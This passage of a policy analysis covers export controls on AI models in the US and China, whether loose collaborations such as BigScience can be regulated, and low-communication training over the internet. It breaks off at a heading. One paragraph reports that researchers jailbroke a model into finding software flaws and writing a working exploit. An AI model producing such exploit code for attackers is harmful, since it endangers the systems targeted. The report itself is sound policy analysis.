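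A more plausible argument, according to Rozenshtein, is that an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon may itself be controlled technology. Harvard Law Review replies that the letter named the models, not particular answers. Rozenshtein adds that export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. A company sued over the directive on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

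These doubts would not help a developer about to hand over the weights themselves. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export law. If BIS had sent such a letter to Meta the day before Meta published Muse Spark Open, the government would have had a stronger claim that there was an export than it had against Anthropic, though Meta could still have challenged the order as a prior restraint. The letter would have achieved almost nothing if it had arrived even a day after publication.

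### What the shutdown achieved

The government acted after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic says that many weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an incentive to play the incident down, and David Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". But if Anthropic's tests are right, the order denied attackers very little that they could not get from other models.

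The controls gave the government a strong bargaining position. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted them after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the power to reimpose them. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests.

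Lutnick could not have made this deal over a published model, because its developer would have had nothing to switch back on. He could only have bargained over the developer's next model.

### Proposals against Chinese open models

American export controls are an awkward way to stop American companies from downloading Chinese weights, because the export is from China. Officials nevertheless suggested in the summer of 2026 that they would impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy describes this as retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. An article in Lawfare mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions were "on the table".

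In their July open letter, the technology companies responded to the charge about distillation as well as the one about safety. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that the signatories wanted the government to distinguish distillation from unlawful misappropriation, and to address misappropriation through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". The distinction is sensible for safety too, because a ban meant to punish copying would apply to a harmless model built from Claude's answers but not to a dangerous model developed without copying.

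The government might have better legal tools than export law. Harvard Law Review considers an executive order on technology from foreign adversaries a poor basis for the Anthropic directive because the order targets imports. The order might suit Chinese weights well for the same reason. Sanctions could conflict with the Berman Amendment, which bars controls on "informational materials", if a court decided that weights were such materials.

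None of these proposals seems to have become a general ban. On 21 November, Bresnick (2026) wrote in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services were helping Chinese models spread.

### Khawam on chokepoints

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once weights are public, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that many users depend on and few companies control. Weights are no longer a chokepoint once they have been uploaded. Computing power seems the most promising remaining chokepoint, since only a few companies make the best chips.

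A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register already requires companies applying to export certain advanced chips from the United States to show that the recipient will screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. Applicants must also list remote users in China, Russia and six other places. On 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim rule on remote access by Chinese companies, according to CNAS (2026).

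Such rules affect training much more than misuse. With the chip speed assumed earlier, training GLM-5.2 would take

7.2 × 10²⁴ / (2 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) = 10⁷ chip-hours

whereas fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens would take about 100. A cloud provider can hardly overlook a customer who rents ten million chip-hours, but 100 look like any other small job. Chip controls may therefore delay the next open model, or make it weaker, without stopping anyone from modifying the last one.

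Large hosting companies are another possible chokepoint, though an attacker with a private server doesn't need them.

### China's draft catalogue

China's government was discussing its own limits by July 2026, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to their most advanced models, and the options went as far as barring public release.

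On 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Exporting a restricted technology requires a licence. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. It would prohibit the export of core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work. Zhao Qiuyan, an industry researcher, told the newspaper that "core" large models were in the prohibited category and "important" ones in the restricted category.

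The effect of export controls on most open-weight developers will depend largely on which models officials consider important. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) suggests that performance rankings matter. A high rank is at best a rough guide to danger, since a model can lead on general tests but be mediocre at biology. CNAS warned in July that officials would make mistakes without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, and that any open model they wrongly approved would spread worldwide.

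AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains how the draft treats different ways of supplying a model.

| What the Chinese company supplies | Treatment in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Access through an API, website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
| A model with restricted technology, deployed overseas | Inside the controls |
| A model in the company's own computing centre overseas | Simplified licensing |
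| Open-source technology | Simplified licensing |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |

A Chinese company keeps sole control of the weights when it offers hosted access, but not when it installs the model in, say, a Gulf telecoms company's data centre. The draft therefore concentrates on the kinds of supply that are hardest to reverse, whereas the American directive in June shut down a service that Anthropic could have switched off at any time. The Chinese approach makes more sense as a way to keep control of weights, and it also lets Chinese companies keep selling their services abroad.

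The Commerce Ministry gave misuse as one reason for the controls, citing systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. The same draft restricts solar-cell technology, so the ministry clearly also wants to protect China's industrial lead.

Exporters have had to register certain overseas transfers since 16 October, pending final rules. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the final catalogue may differ from the draft. The previous amendment took effect on the day the two ministries announced it (China's Ministry of Commerce, *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告*, 2025), so developers may get little warning this time. The draft did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November.

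### A first release under the draft

Suppose the draft becomes law unchanged, and Cedar, the invented non-profit laboratory in Shanghai, wants to put a new model's weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence. Cedar has never shown the weights to anyone outside the laboratory.

Cedar first has to find out whether the model contains technology on the list. If Cedar trained the model on key sensitive national data, it probably cannot export the model at all. If officials consider the model neither core nor important, Cedar can probably publish it freely. A restricted model is the difficult case.

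Cedar would probably need a licence before the first upload. It cannot safely rely on the exclusion for public technology, because its weights are not public yet. The exclusion could be read to cover planned open releases, but then any developer could avoid the controls by publishing, and there would be little reason to offer simplified licences for open-source exports.

The effect of a "simplified" licence would depend on what it required. If Cedar only had to fill in a form, the licence would add a record of who had published what. If officials required test results from a maliciously fine-tuned version, they would have one of the strongest checks on open weights anywhere, because they could still refuse a licence before the weights were released. Officials would also need testers who could judge the results quickly, or each application could take months.

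Cedar might also upload the weights to a Chinese website first, then argue that this was a domestic publication and that the weights were already public when anyone abroad downloaded them. Officials could close this gap by treating any unrestricted upload as an export, though a phone call to Cedar's director would probably be enough.

A fine-tuned successor would raise the question again because the original weights would be public but the new ones would not. Assessing each new set of weights separately would be sensible, since later training alone can add significant dangerous capabilities, as it did with GLM-5.3.

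If officials approved the first release and changed their minds a week later, they could only make Cedar delete its page and withhold its next model.

### Power over companies and over copies

| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A domestic company's unpublished weights | Can demand a licence by letter, but the company can sue | Could demand a licence under the draft, or press the company not to publish |
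| A domestic company's hosted service for foreigners | Suspended one in June 2026, on a doubtful legal basis | Leaves such services outside the draft |
| Foreign weights hosted by domestic companies | Has considered liability and sanctions | Can act through its rules on public AI services |
| Copies already abroad | Can press companies that depend on American chips, clouds or banks | Can stop its developers from supporting or updating the model |

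The Chinese and American governments both have a great deal of power over companies in their own territory. China's is probably greater before a release, because a Chinese company would find it much harder than Anthropic or Meta would to challenge its government in court. The United States has more influence over what happens to a model abroad, because many foreign data centres use American chips. But this influence applies to companies that want to keep buying chips or using American banks, and is of little use against a criminal group that already has the weights and a server.

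### Whether restrictions move users to less supervised models

Opponents of export controls argue that people who lose access to one model will use another, often with less supervision. According to an article in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development would push users worldwide towards Chinese open models, because most governments, universities and start-ups cannot afford to train their own. The belief that denying rivals access to AI keeps the United States ahead is a fallacy, according to an article in Lawfare.

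The June directive gave this argument some support. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to secure its own AI. A European company that relied on Fable and lost it overnight now has a good reason to prefer weights it can keep. If it switches to running a Chinese open model on its own servers, no developer will be monitoring for misuse.

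Attackers are a different matter, because many of them will already have chosen whichever model helps them most. Let *c* be how much a model could help with an attack, and *b* the share of harmful requests that its safeguards block. The help an attacker gets is roughly

(1 − b) × c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best hosted model has c = 1 and b = 0.95, and that an older open model has c = 0.5 and b = 0 once someone has removed its refusals. The hosted model gives an attacker 0.05 and the open one 0.5. A well-informed attacker already uses the open model, so switching off the hosted one changes nothing for them. Switching it off could make things worse if it led less informed attackers to discover the open model.

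Suppose a developer plans to publish a stronger open model with c = 0.8. If it does, the help available to the well-informed attacker rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If a government stops it, that help stays at 0.5, and the attacker cannot move to anything less supervised than a model on a private server. The argument that restrictions move users to less supervised models is therefore a good objection to cutting off hosted services, but a much weaker one to holding back dangerous weights.

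The case against controls is stronger if a foreign rival will publish an equally capable model anyway. American opponents of controls usually have China in mind, and before October they could reasonably assume that Chinese developers would continue to publish their best models. CNAS has since described the draft catalogue as a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open weights. Each country's restrictions would achieve more if the other also restricted its strongest models.

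Export controls also don't cover domestic attackers. Another Just Security article makes this point and argues for deciding model by model, because blanket controls would force developers to check the identity of everyone who wanted the weights. For a model too dangerous to publish, a domestic rule against release would cover both foreign and domestic attackers without requiring anyone to check downloaders' nationality.

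Neither government can enforce such a rule on the other's developers, but they now have a forum where they can discuss it. AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

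## Whether a research collaboration such as BigScience can be regulated

Export controls and laws on developers both work only if a government can find whoever holds the weights and give them an order. This is fairly easy with an in-house developer, because one organisation employs the researchers, controls the computers and decides whether to publish, so officials know whom to write to and whom to fine. A loose collaboration of researchers therefore seems much harder to regulate.

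BigScience is a good test of this claim. Its participants trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, and published the weights in July 2022 without setting up a legal entity. They also described their way of working in unusual detail, so it is fairly clear who could have stopped them.

### Three meanings of "decentralised"

People call AI development decentralised when the developers work for many institutions, when the computers are in many places under different owners, or when strangers modify a model after its release. It is hard to say who is responsible when the developers are scattered. For anyone trying to detect or stop a training run, scattered computers are a bigger problem. Modification by strangers has little to do with where the developers or computers are, since it happens to any open-weight model that people find useful.

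BigScience's participants lived in 38 countries, but they trained their model, BLOOM, on 384 chips in a single French supercomputer. When a model is trained over the internet, the computers are dispersed as well. Outsiders can modify BLOOM just as they can modify Muse Spark Open, which Meta built entirely in-house.

EU law hardly regulates the people who make these modifications. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. BigScience fine-tuned BLOOM on 13 billion tokens to make BLOOMZ, which is better at following instructions. BLOOM had trained on 366 billion tokens, so the fine-tuning took less than 4% of the original compute, and anyone else who did the same today would take on no duties. This gap is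 the same whether a company or a thousand volunteers built the original model, so the comparison between them depends on the people and the computers.

### How BigScience worked

BigScience grew out of conversations between Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and two people from French public computing. Stéphane Requena worked for GENCI, the publicly funded body that owns the Jean Zay supercomputer, and Pierre-François Lavallée worked for IDRIS, the national centre that operates it. In February 2021, Hugging Face staff and French researchers applied for 5 million hours of computing time, according to BigScience's *Short history*. They wanted researchers outside the richest companies to be able to build and study a large model. Once more than 200 people had joined, the founders organised the project as a one-year research workshop.

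The number of participants depends on whom one counts. GENCI's *Delivery of the largest "open science" multilingual language model ever produced* (2022) mentions a thousand researchers. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, report that over 1,200 people registered, but they could identify only 365 of them as contributors to the published results. Registering took little commitment. BigScience's guide to its working groups made every newcomer an adviser by default, a role that might involve little more than reading a newsletter every two weeks.

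Nobody could reasonably hold such a person responsible for BLOOM. Even among the 365, many worked on law, ethics, documentation or collecting texts in particular languages. Akiki and colleagues think far fewer people could have trained a multilingual model: some of the modelling groups, the engineers and a team to filter an existing dataset.

Formally, the participants shared power widely. The number of working groups grew from ten to thirty, and each group was supposed to address the concerns of everyone who was affected by a decision or had relevant expertise before going ahead with it. BigScience's *Organization* describes a scientific steering committee of all the participants, about 260 at the time, which could give only non-binding advice.

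In practice, Hugging Face had much more influence than anyone else. Wolf was the general chair and could ask the chairs of working groups to step down. Most discussions took place on the company's Slack. Two of its employees managed the programme, one full-time. When the search for consensus threatened a deadline, Hugging Face often put in its own resources. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would otherwise have achieved as much as it did.

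The French computing bodies, GENCI and IDRIS, had the clearest power to refuse BigScience. A two-thirds majority of a committee of people connected with the Jean Zay supercomputer could veto decisions about how BigScience used the machine and what data went onto it. National restrictions also limited who could use the machine directly, so a volunteer who joined the engineering group did not automatically get access. But the veto did not cover publication of the model, and GENCI and IDRIS apparently had no formal say in what happened to the finished weights after they left Jean Zay.

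### Publication and the licence

An early plan left it to the organisers to decide whether to publish the model openly or put it behind a login for researchers. Wolf was one of four chairs of the working group on sharing the model. It is not clear who made the final decision. Hugging Face hosted BLOOM on its website under BigScience's name. The company could have refused, but a participant with a copy could then have uploaded the model elsewhere.

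A refusal would have been difficult for other reasons too. The organisers had named openness as a main value when they applied for computing time, and the participants had worked, mostly unpaid, towards a public release. Unlike Meta, BigScience had no products that could use an unpublished model, so withholding BLOOM would have meant failing at its main aim.

The BigScience participants worried about misuse and at first discussed a licence that would prohibit commercial use. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022) explains that commercial use was hard to define and often less relevant to harm than other features of an application. The participants therefore wrote a Responsible AI Licence with 13 restrictions on particular uses. The restrictions drew on the model's documentation, the views of participants from several disciplines, and early drafts of laws such as the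 EU AI Act.

The licence also shows how awkward it is to have no legal entity. It identifies the licensor as "the participants of BigScience" (BigScience, 2022). If a company broke the terms, a contributor could perhaps sue, but no volunteer had a budget for that. The website for a later, more general version, the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, advises people who think their restricted use is harmless to contact the licensor, which for BLOOM could mean writing to more than a thousand people.

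The licence also says that contributors are not liable to users for damage, except where the law requires it. Because this is an agreement between the contributors and whoever downloads the model, it would not prevent a regulator from imposing a fine, and it might not protect the contributors from a claim by someone else whom a user had harmed.

### How much compute BLOOM used

Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, give the exact size of the model as 176.247 billion parameters. All of them work on every token, so the usual estimate is

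C ≈ 6 × (176.247 × 10⁹) × (366 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP

The hardware gives a rough check. The final run used 1,082,990 chip-hours, and in the fastest configuration each chip performed 1.56 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the chips had run at that speed throughout, they would have performed about 6.1 × 10²³ operations. This is probably too high, because it assumes the best speed for every hour that BigScience used. (GENCI gives 5 million hours for the training, which seems to be the size of the whole grant.)

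By either estimate, BLOOM is above the EU's threshold of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models and far below the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Using the first estimate, it would have needed about 26 times as much compute to reach the higher threshold. On the 384 chips that BigScience used, this would have taken

10²⁵ / (384 × 1.56 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds

or more than five years. A project could use more of the machine, but Jean Zay had only about 2,700 chips in all when BigScience began, and by 2022 more than a thousand research projects were using it. Nobody could have taken over most of a national supercomputer for months without its operators noticing. A collaboration that depends on a public machine therefore has little chance of training a very large model in secret.

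Providers of general-purpose models that were already on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. If BLOOM's release counts as commercial, somebody has to meet the general duties on copyright and training data by that date.

### Who counts as the provider

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model that several organisations build together is usually the coordinator, but it can be the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts. According to the law firm Freshfields, this rule also applies to a "collaborative", which seems a good description of BigScience. A platform does not become the provider merely because someone uploads a model to it.

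Hugging Face would most likely count as the provider of BLOOM. It started and managed the project and supplied its general chair, so it did much more than host the files. But it could point out that the European Commission defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market under their own name or trademark, and BLOOM was released under BigScience's name. An informal collaboration of volunteers is also unlikely to have had a contract appointing a coordinator, and Hugging Face could say that it only helped the participants carry out what they had agreed among themselves.

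These arguments look fairly weak given how much the company did, but they might succeed for a more loosely run project. If a cloud company donated chips to a group of volunteers but lent them no managers and took no part in their decisions, the Commission might have to treat the group itself as the provider. The group would have no address or bank account, and perhaps no members who could still be reached. BigScience's organised work ended with a workshop on 27 May 2022, several weeks before BLOOM came out. Some groups carried on, but a regulator who needed an incident report a year later could not have relied on them.

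The rule may also discourage companies from organising projects properly. Akiki and colleagues advise future collaborations to put significant resources into programme management from the start. A company that follows this advice is more likely to count as the provider, and so to take on the duties, than one that donates the same chips but takes no further part in the project.

Whoever allocates the computing time could solve most of this problem by requiring applicants to name, before training starts, an existing organisation that accepts the provider's duties and has the power to refuse publication. GENCI could have asked for this in 2021. It would have required very little work from BigScience, and much less than setting up a legal entity. The participants considered creating one but rejected the idea because it would have taken too long, and because employees of technology companies could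 join an informal project more easily, without approval from several layers of management. They could still have joined informally if Hugging Face alone had signed a form accepting the provider's duties.

Some companies with cautious legal departments stayed out of BigScience because it had no legal entity. Without one, BigScience also could not pay contributors or cover costs such as licence fees for data. A collaboration that wants to do more than BigScience did will probably need a legal entity for its own purposes.

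### Comparing the developers on five tests

A regulator can enforce a rule much more easily if there is a legal person to address, assets to penalise, someone able to stop the release, a known training site and jurisdiction over the people involved. The table compares developers on these five points from a European regulator's position. It includes Z.ai because in-house developers differ considerably, and EleutherAI because it is an even less formal collaboration than BigScience.

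| Test | Meta | BigScience | EleutherAI in early 2022 | Z.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal person | Yes | None of its own, but Hugging Face coordinated it | None | Yes, in Beijing |
| Assets | Very large, with a big European business | None of its own | Hardly any | Probably mostly outside Europe |
| Someone able to stop the release | Senior executives | GENCI and IDRIS during training, then mainly Hugging Face | The lead developers, or the cloud company during training | Senior executives or the Chinese government |
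| Known training site | The company can identify it | Yes, publicly | Yes, the cloud company's data centre | Hard to check from Europe |
| Jurisdiction | United States, with strong EU leverage | France for the computer, 38 countries for the people | Mainly the United States | China |

BigScience on its own would fail the tests for a legal person and assets. With Hugging Face as provider, it passes both, and the maximum EU fine would be at least €15 million. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, BLOOM's final training run cost about $2.2 million. The coordinator would probably take a fine several times that size seriously.

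Fining the volunteers would be impractical and mostly unfair, but a public body such as GENCI could refuse computing time to anyone who had ignored its conditions. For many academics, that would be a more serious penalty than a modest fine. BLOOM's paper lists several hundred of the researchers by name, which would help such a body identify them.

A collaboration such as BigScience is hardest to regulate when it comes to the decision to stop a release. At Meta, two named officers sign off on the risk, so a regulator can ask them what they knew. In a collaboration that works by consensus, many people can object, but no particular person has a duty to refuse. An ethicist who thinks a model is too dangerous may be only one of several hundred participants, most of whom have spent a year working towards publication. In a survey after the project, most of those who suggested changes asked for more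 steering, so participants seem to have noticed the general problem, though only 24 people responded.

American state laws have a different gap, because their fuller duties depend on the developer's annual revenue, and a collaboration may have none unless the law also counts a sponsor's revenue. This would not have mattered for BLOOM, because its compute was less than 1/250 of the state threshold.

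EleutherAI was a collaboration without a strong coordinator. It began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to build an open alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3. Le Scao and colleagues describe it as the only non-corporate developer of large language models outside China before BigScience. In February 2022, its members published GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters trained on chips supplied by the cloud company CoreWeave. A regulator wanting to intervene could have written to a few leading volunteers, but only CoreWeave had a business to lose.

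GPT-NeoX was also small, with 20 billion parameters. A model of that size needs more than 800 billion training tokens to reach even 10²³ FLOP, and GPT-NeoX used far fewer. In 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit institute with paid staff. Informal groups that last tend to need salaries, grants and contracts, which are hard to sustain without a legal entity. The projects most likely to escape a regulator are therefore usually those with the least money to train a dangerous model.

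### What collaborations document

BigScience disclosed much more about its work than most companies. Le Scao and colleagues describe the 498 datasets used to train BLOOM and their sources. The participants asked some owners, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission, and made 223 of the datasets available to others. They also published a log of the problems they had during training. These disclosures would have made it easy for a regulator to check the data summary that the AI Act requires.

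The participants had good reasons to write so much down, since people in different countries who cannot meet in an office need shared documents, and researchers get credit for publishing. BigScience gave everyone read access to its working documents by default. A company has fewer reasons to do this, and often has a competitor that could benefit from reading them.

But documenting a model does not test it for dangerous capabilities. Jernite and colleagues divide BLOOM's evaluations into three kinds, covering how the model represented language, how well it did useful tasks, and what social biases it had. None of these would have shown whether BLOOM could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. The gap probably did no harm in 2022, since BLOOM was much too weak to help seriously with either.

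BigScience's openness would become a problem with a near-frontier model. Its organisers invited the whole workshop to propose evaluations, then held an event to put them into a common format. This is a good way to find biases in 46 languages, but not to find out how a model could be made more useful to terrorists, because the methods and results of such tests should go to as few people as possible. A collaboration could ask a small closed group or a government institute to run these tests. Before training, it would have to agree to this and to letting the testers block publication without telling most participants exactly why.

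A large membership does not necessarily make a leak of the weights more likely, because only a small share of the participants could copy files from Jean Zay. A leak might be more likely at a company where hundreds of engineers can access the weights than in a collaboration with a thousand members but only twenty accounts on the supercomputer.

### When the in-house developer is abroad

The claim that in-house developers are easier to regulate depends on the regulator having power over them. A French official who wanted to stop BLOOM in the spring of 2022 could have spoken to IDRIS and GENCI, which depended on public money, and to Hugging Face. All three had staff in France. That official could have done very little about GLM-5.3 in August 2026, even though its developer, Z.ai, is a company with an address, executives and a single decision-maker. A European fine might have been hard to collect,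 and would have come after the weights were public.

For European regulators, the location of the computer and the coordinator seems to matter more than the number of people who took part. The situation is different for regulators elsewhere. Chinese officials would find Z.ai easy to regulate and BigScience almost impossible. An American agency would have had some influence over BigScience through Hugging Face and the US employers of many participants, but none over the computer in France.

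In-house developers are also easier to regulate when a duty lasts for years. Z.ai, for example, will probably still exist in three years and wants to sell its next model. Requirements to report incidents, update documents or warn users about a fault suit such a company, even a foreign one, better than a workshop with a planned end date. Requirements that take effect before training, such as naming a responsible organisation or filtering the data, suit a collaboration well, because it has to apply to somebody for computing time.

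### Today's collaborations

Few current projects closely resemble BigScience, which had a thousand volunteers. Its direct successor, BigCode, has published models for writing computer code. Two companies run it, Hugging Face and the software firm ServiceNow, so a regulator could easily identify a coordinator.

Most of the larger public projects now consist of institutions. OpenEuroLLM brings together about twenty universities, companies and computing centres to build models for European languages, with Charles University in Prague as coordinator. Because the project is EU-funded, its members had to agree who was responsible for what before they received the money. That agreement makes the Commission's rule on consortia easy to apply, and GENCI could have required roughly the same of BigScience.

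The Swiss model Apertus shows how far such projects can get. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre published it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it used roughly

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Apertus was trained with about 16 times as much compute as BLOOM. That is nearly two-thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so a moderately larger successor would cross it. But no research collaboration seems to be near the frontier. Apertus was well behind the best open-weight models when it came out, and the leading models in the government tests and public rankings of 2026 all came from companies.

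A collaboration large enough to train a frontier model on a central computer would probably have a legal entity that a regulator could address, mainly because of the cost. At the prices used earlier, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $280 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A government might pay that for a national model, or a rich donor for an open one, but either would almost certainly want a contract with an organisation that could receive the money and be accountable for how it was spent.

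## Training over the internet without a central operator

A network of participants can train one model together over ordinary internet connections, using their own chips in many different places. They don't need the single large computer that a research collaboration such as BigScience still relies on, and whose operator can refuse to run the training. If such networks could train frontier models, a regulator might find no large data centre to inspect and no company to contact.

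Training runs over the internet are a long way from large-scale training without a central operator. The largest published run used only slightly more training compute than BLOOM, and each of the main runs has had a start-up behind it that a regulator could have identified.

### Why training normally needs fast links

Training a large model on one chip would take too long, so developers make several copies of the model and give each copy a different share of the text. At every step, each copy processes a batch of text and computes a gradient, a list of small changes, one for each weight. The copies then average their gradients and all make the same change, so they stay identical. For a model with hundreds of billions of weights, the copies have to exchange hundreds of billions of numbers at every step.

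Special cables inside a data centre can handle the data exchanged during training, but a home internet connection can't. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters that needed about 235,000 training steps. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, the exchange at each step would take about eight days and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

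Large companies also train across several sites, mostly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. They call this "distributed" training, and reserve "decentralised" for runs in which a community contributes the chips and no central body coordinates them. The distinction matters for regulation because distributed training still has a single company in charge that can be regulated.

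### How low-communication training works

The best-known way to reduce the traffic is DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train its own copy of the model alone for H steps, using its own share of the data. If the shared weights at the start are θ, and site i ends up with weights θᵢ, then the average change across k sites is

Δ = (1/k) × Σ (θ − θᵢ)

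The sites use Δ to update the shared weights, and each starts the next round from the result. (DiLoCo also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, which worked better than plain averaging.)

Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters, training takes 100,000 steps, and each site sends 32 bits per parameter in each exchange. Each site then sends 40 gigabytes per exchange.

| | Exchange at every step | Exchange every 500 steps |
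| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of exchanges | 100,000 | 200 |
| Data each site uploads | 4,000 terabytes | 8 terabytes |
| Upload time at 60 megabits per second | About 17 years | About 12 days |

Douillard and colleagues found that eight sites exchanging updates every 500 steps did slightly better than ordinary training with the same compute. Their models had at most 400 million parameters, however. According to Epoch AI, later experiments suggest that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as dividing the compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to train an equally good model.

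Developers can also compress each exchange. In the method that the start-up Covenant AI used for its model Covenant-72B, each participant sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, and saves the rest to add to later rounds. Each change takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to give its position, so the saving is

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

The participants exchanged changes every 30 steps and sent about 4,400 times less data than they would have with full exchanges at every step. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each round took 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication.

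The reported download limit was 500 megabits per second for each node. Each participant had to fetch about 2 gigabytes from each of roughly 16 others, which would take more than eight minutes at that speed. So the limit probably applied to each of a participant's eight chips, for a total of about 4 gigabits per second. That speed is ordinary for a data centre but not for a home. Participants also needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which few hobbyists own.

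Another approach is to split the model so that each participant holds only a few layers and passes its results to whoever holds the next ones. This lets people with much smaller chips take part. As a model gets wider, the computation grows faster than the traffic between layers, so slow links matter less for larger models. The start-up Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way on more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips around the world.

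*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) goes further by giving each block of layers its own training task, so that the block can learn without waiting for the others. In small tests, the result was nearly as good as with ordinary training. In simulations of slow networks, however, quality dropped sharply once fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived on time.

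### What people have trained this way

The table covers pre-training, in which a network builds a model from random weights. The compute figures use the usual formula.

| Model | Organiser | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved only, up to 14 sites |
| Consilience, first run (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved only |
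| Node0-7.5B (September 2025) | Pluralis | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Volunteers with consumer chips |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Open to anyone, at least 70 |
| Pluralis-8B (May 2026) | Pluralis | 8 billion | 531.8 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Open, but mostly Pluralis's own chips |
| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | Pluralis | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | No figure |

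The details of the Pluralis runs come from Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, which describes the newest run as a systems test. The figures for INTELLECT-1 and Consilience are from Lidin and colleagues, who also compared the two models with Covenant-72B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% and INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%. Consilience scored 24.2%, which is no better than guessing among four answers.

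Covenant-72B slightly beat Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which scored 65.6% and was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. This is good evidence that strangers can train a working model of that size over the internet, but weaker evidence that they can do so as efficiently as a data centre, because LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and Covenant AI had newer training data. A model that only matches LLaMA-2 poses little risk in 2026.

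Some of the best-known models trained over the internet are fine-tuned versions of other companies' models. Prime Intellect, for example, made INTELLECT-2 by improving Alibaba's QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning. More than 800 machines generated attempts at problems, and a smaller group used the scored attempts to update the weights. This kind of training suits scattered machines because the machines generating attempts can use weights that are a few steps out of date.

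The results are mixed. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they are unsure whether decentralised training was the cause. Prime Intellect later trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting. Nous Research had more success with Hermes 4.3, another fine-tuned model, which it trained on 24 nodes of its Psyche network. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that this version beat one the company had trained in the ordinary way.

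A network training over the internet could produce a dangerous model much sooner by fine-tuning than by pre-training, because it would start with the abilities of the best open-weight model available. Z.ai's later training, for example, more than doubled its model's scores at building attacks. But a team with rented chips in one data centre can already fine-tune an open model more easily, so internet training adds little to this risk for now.

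### The gap to frontier runs

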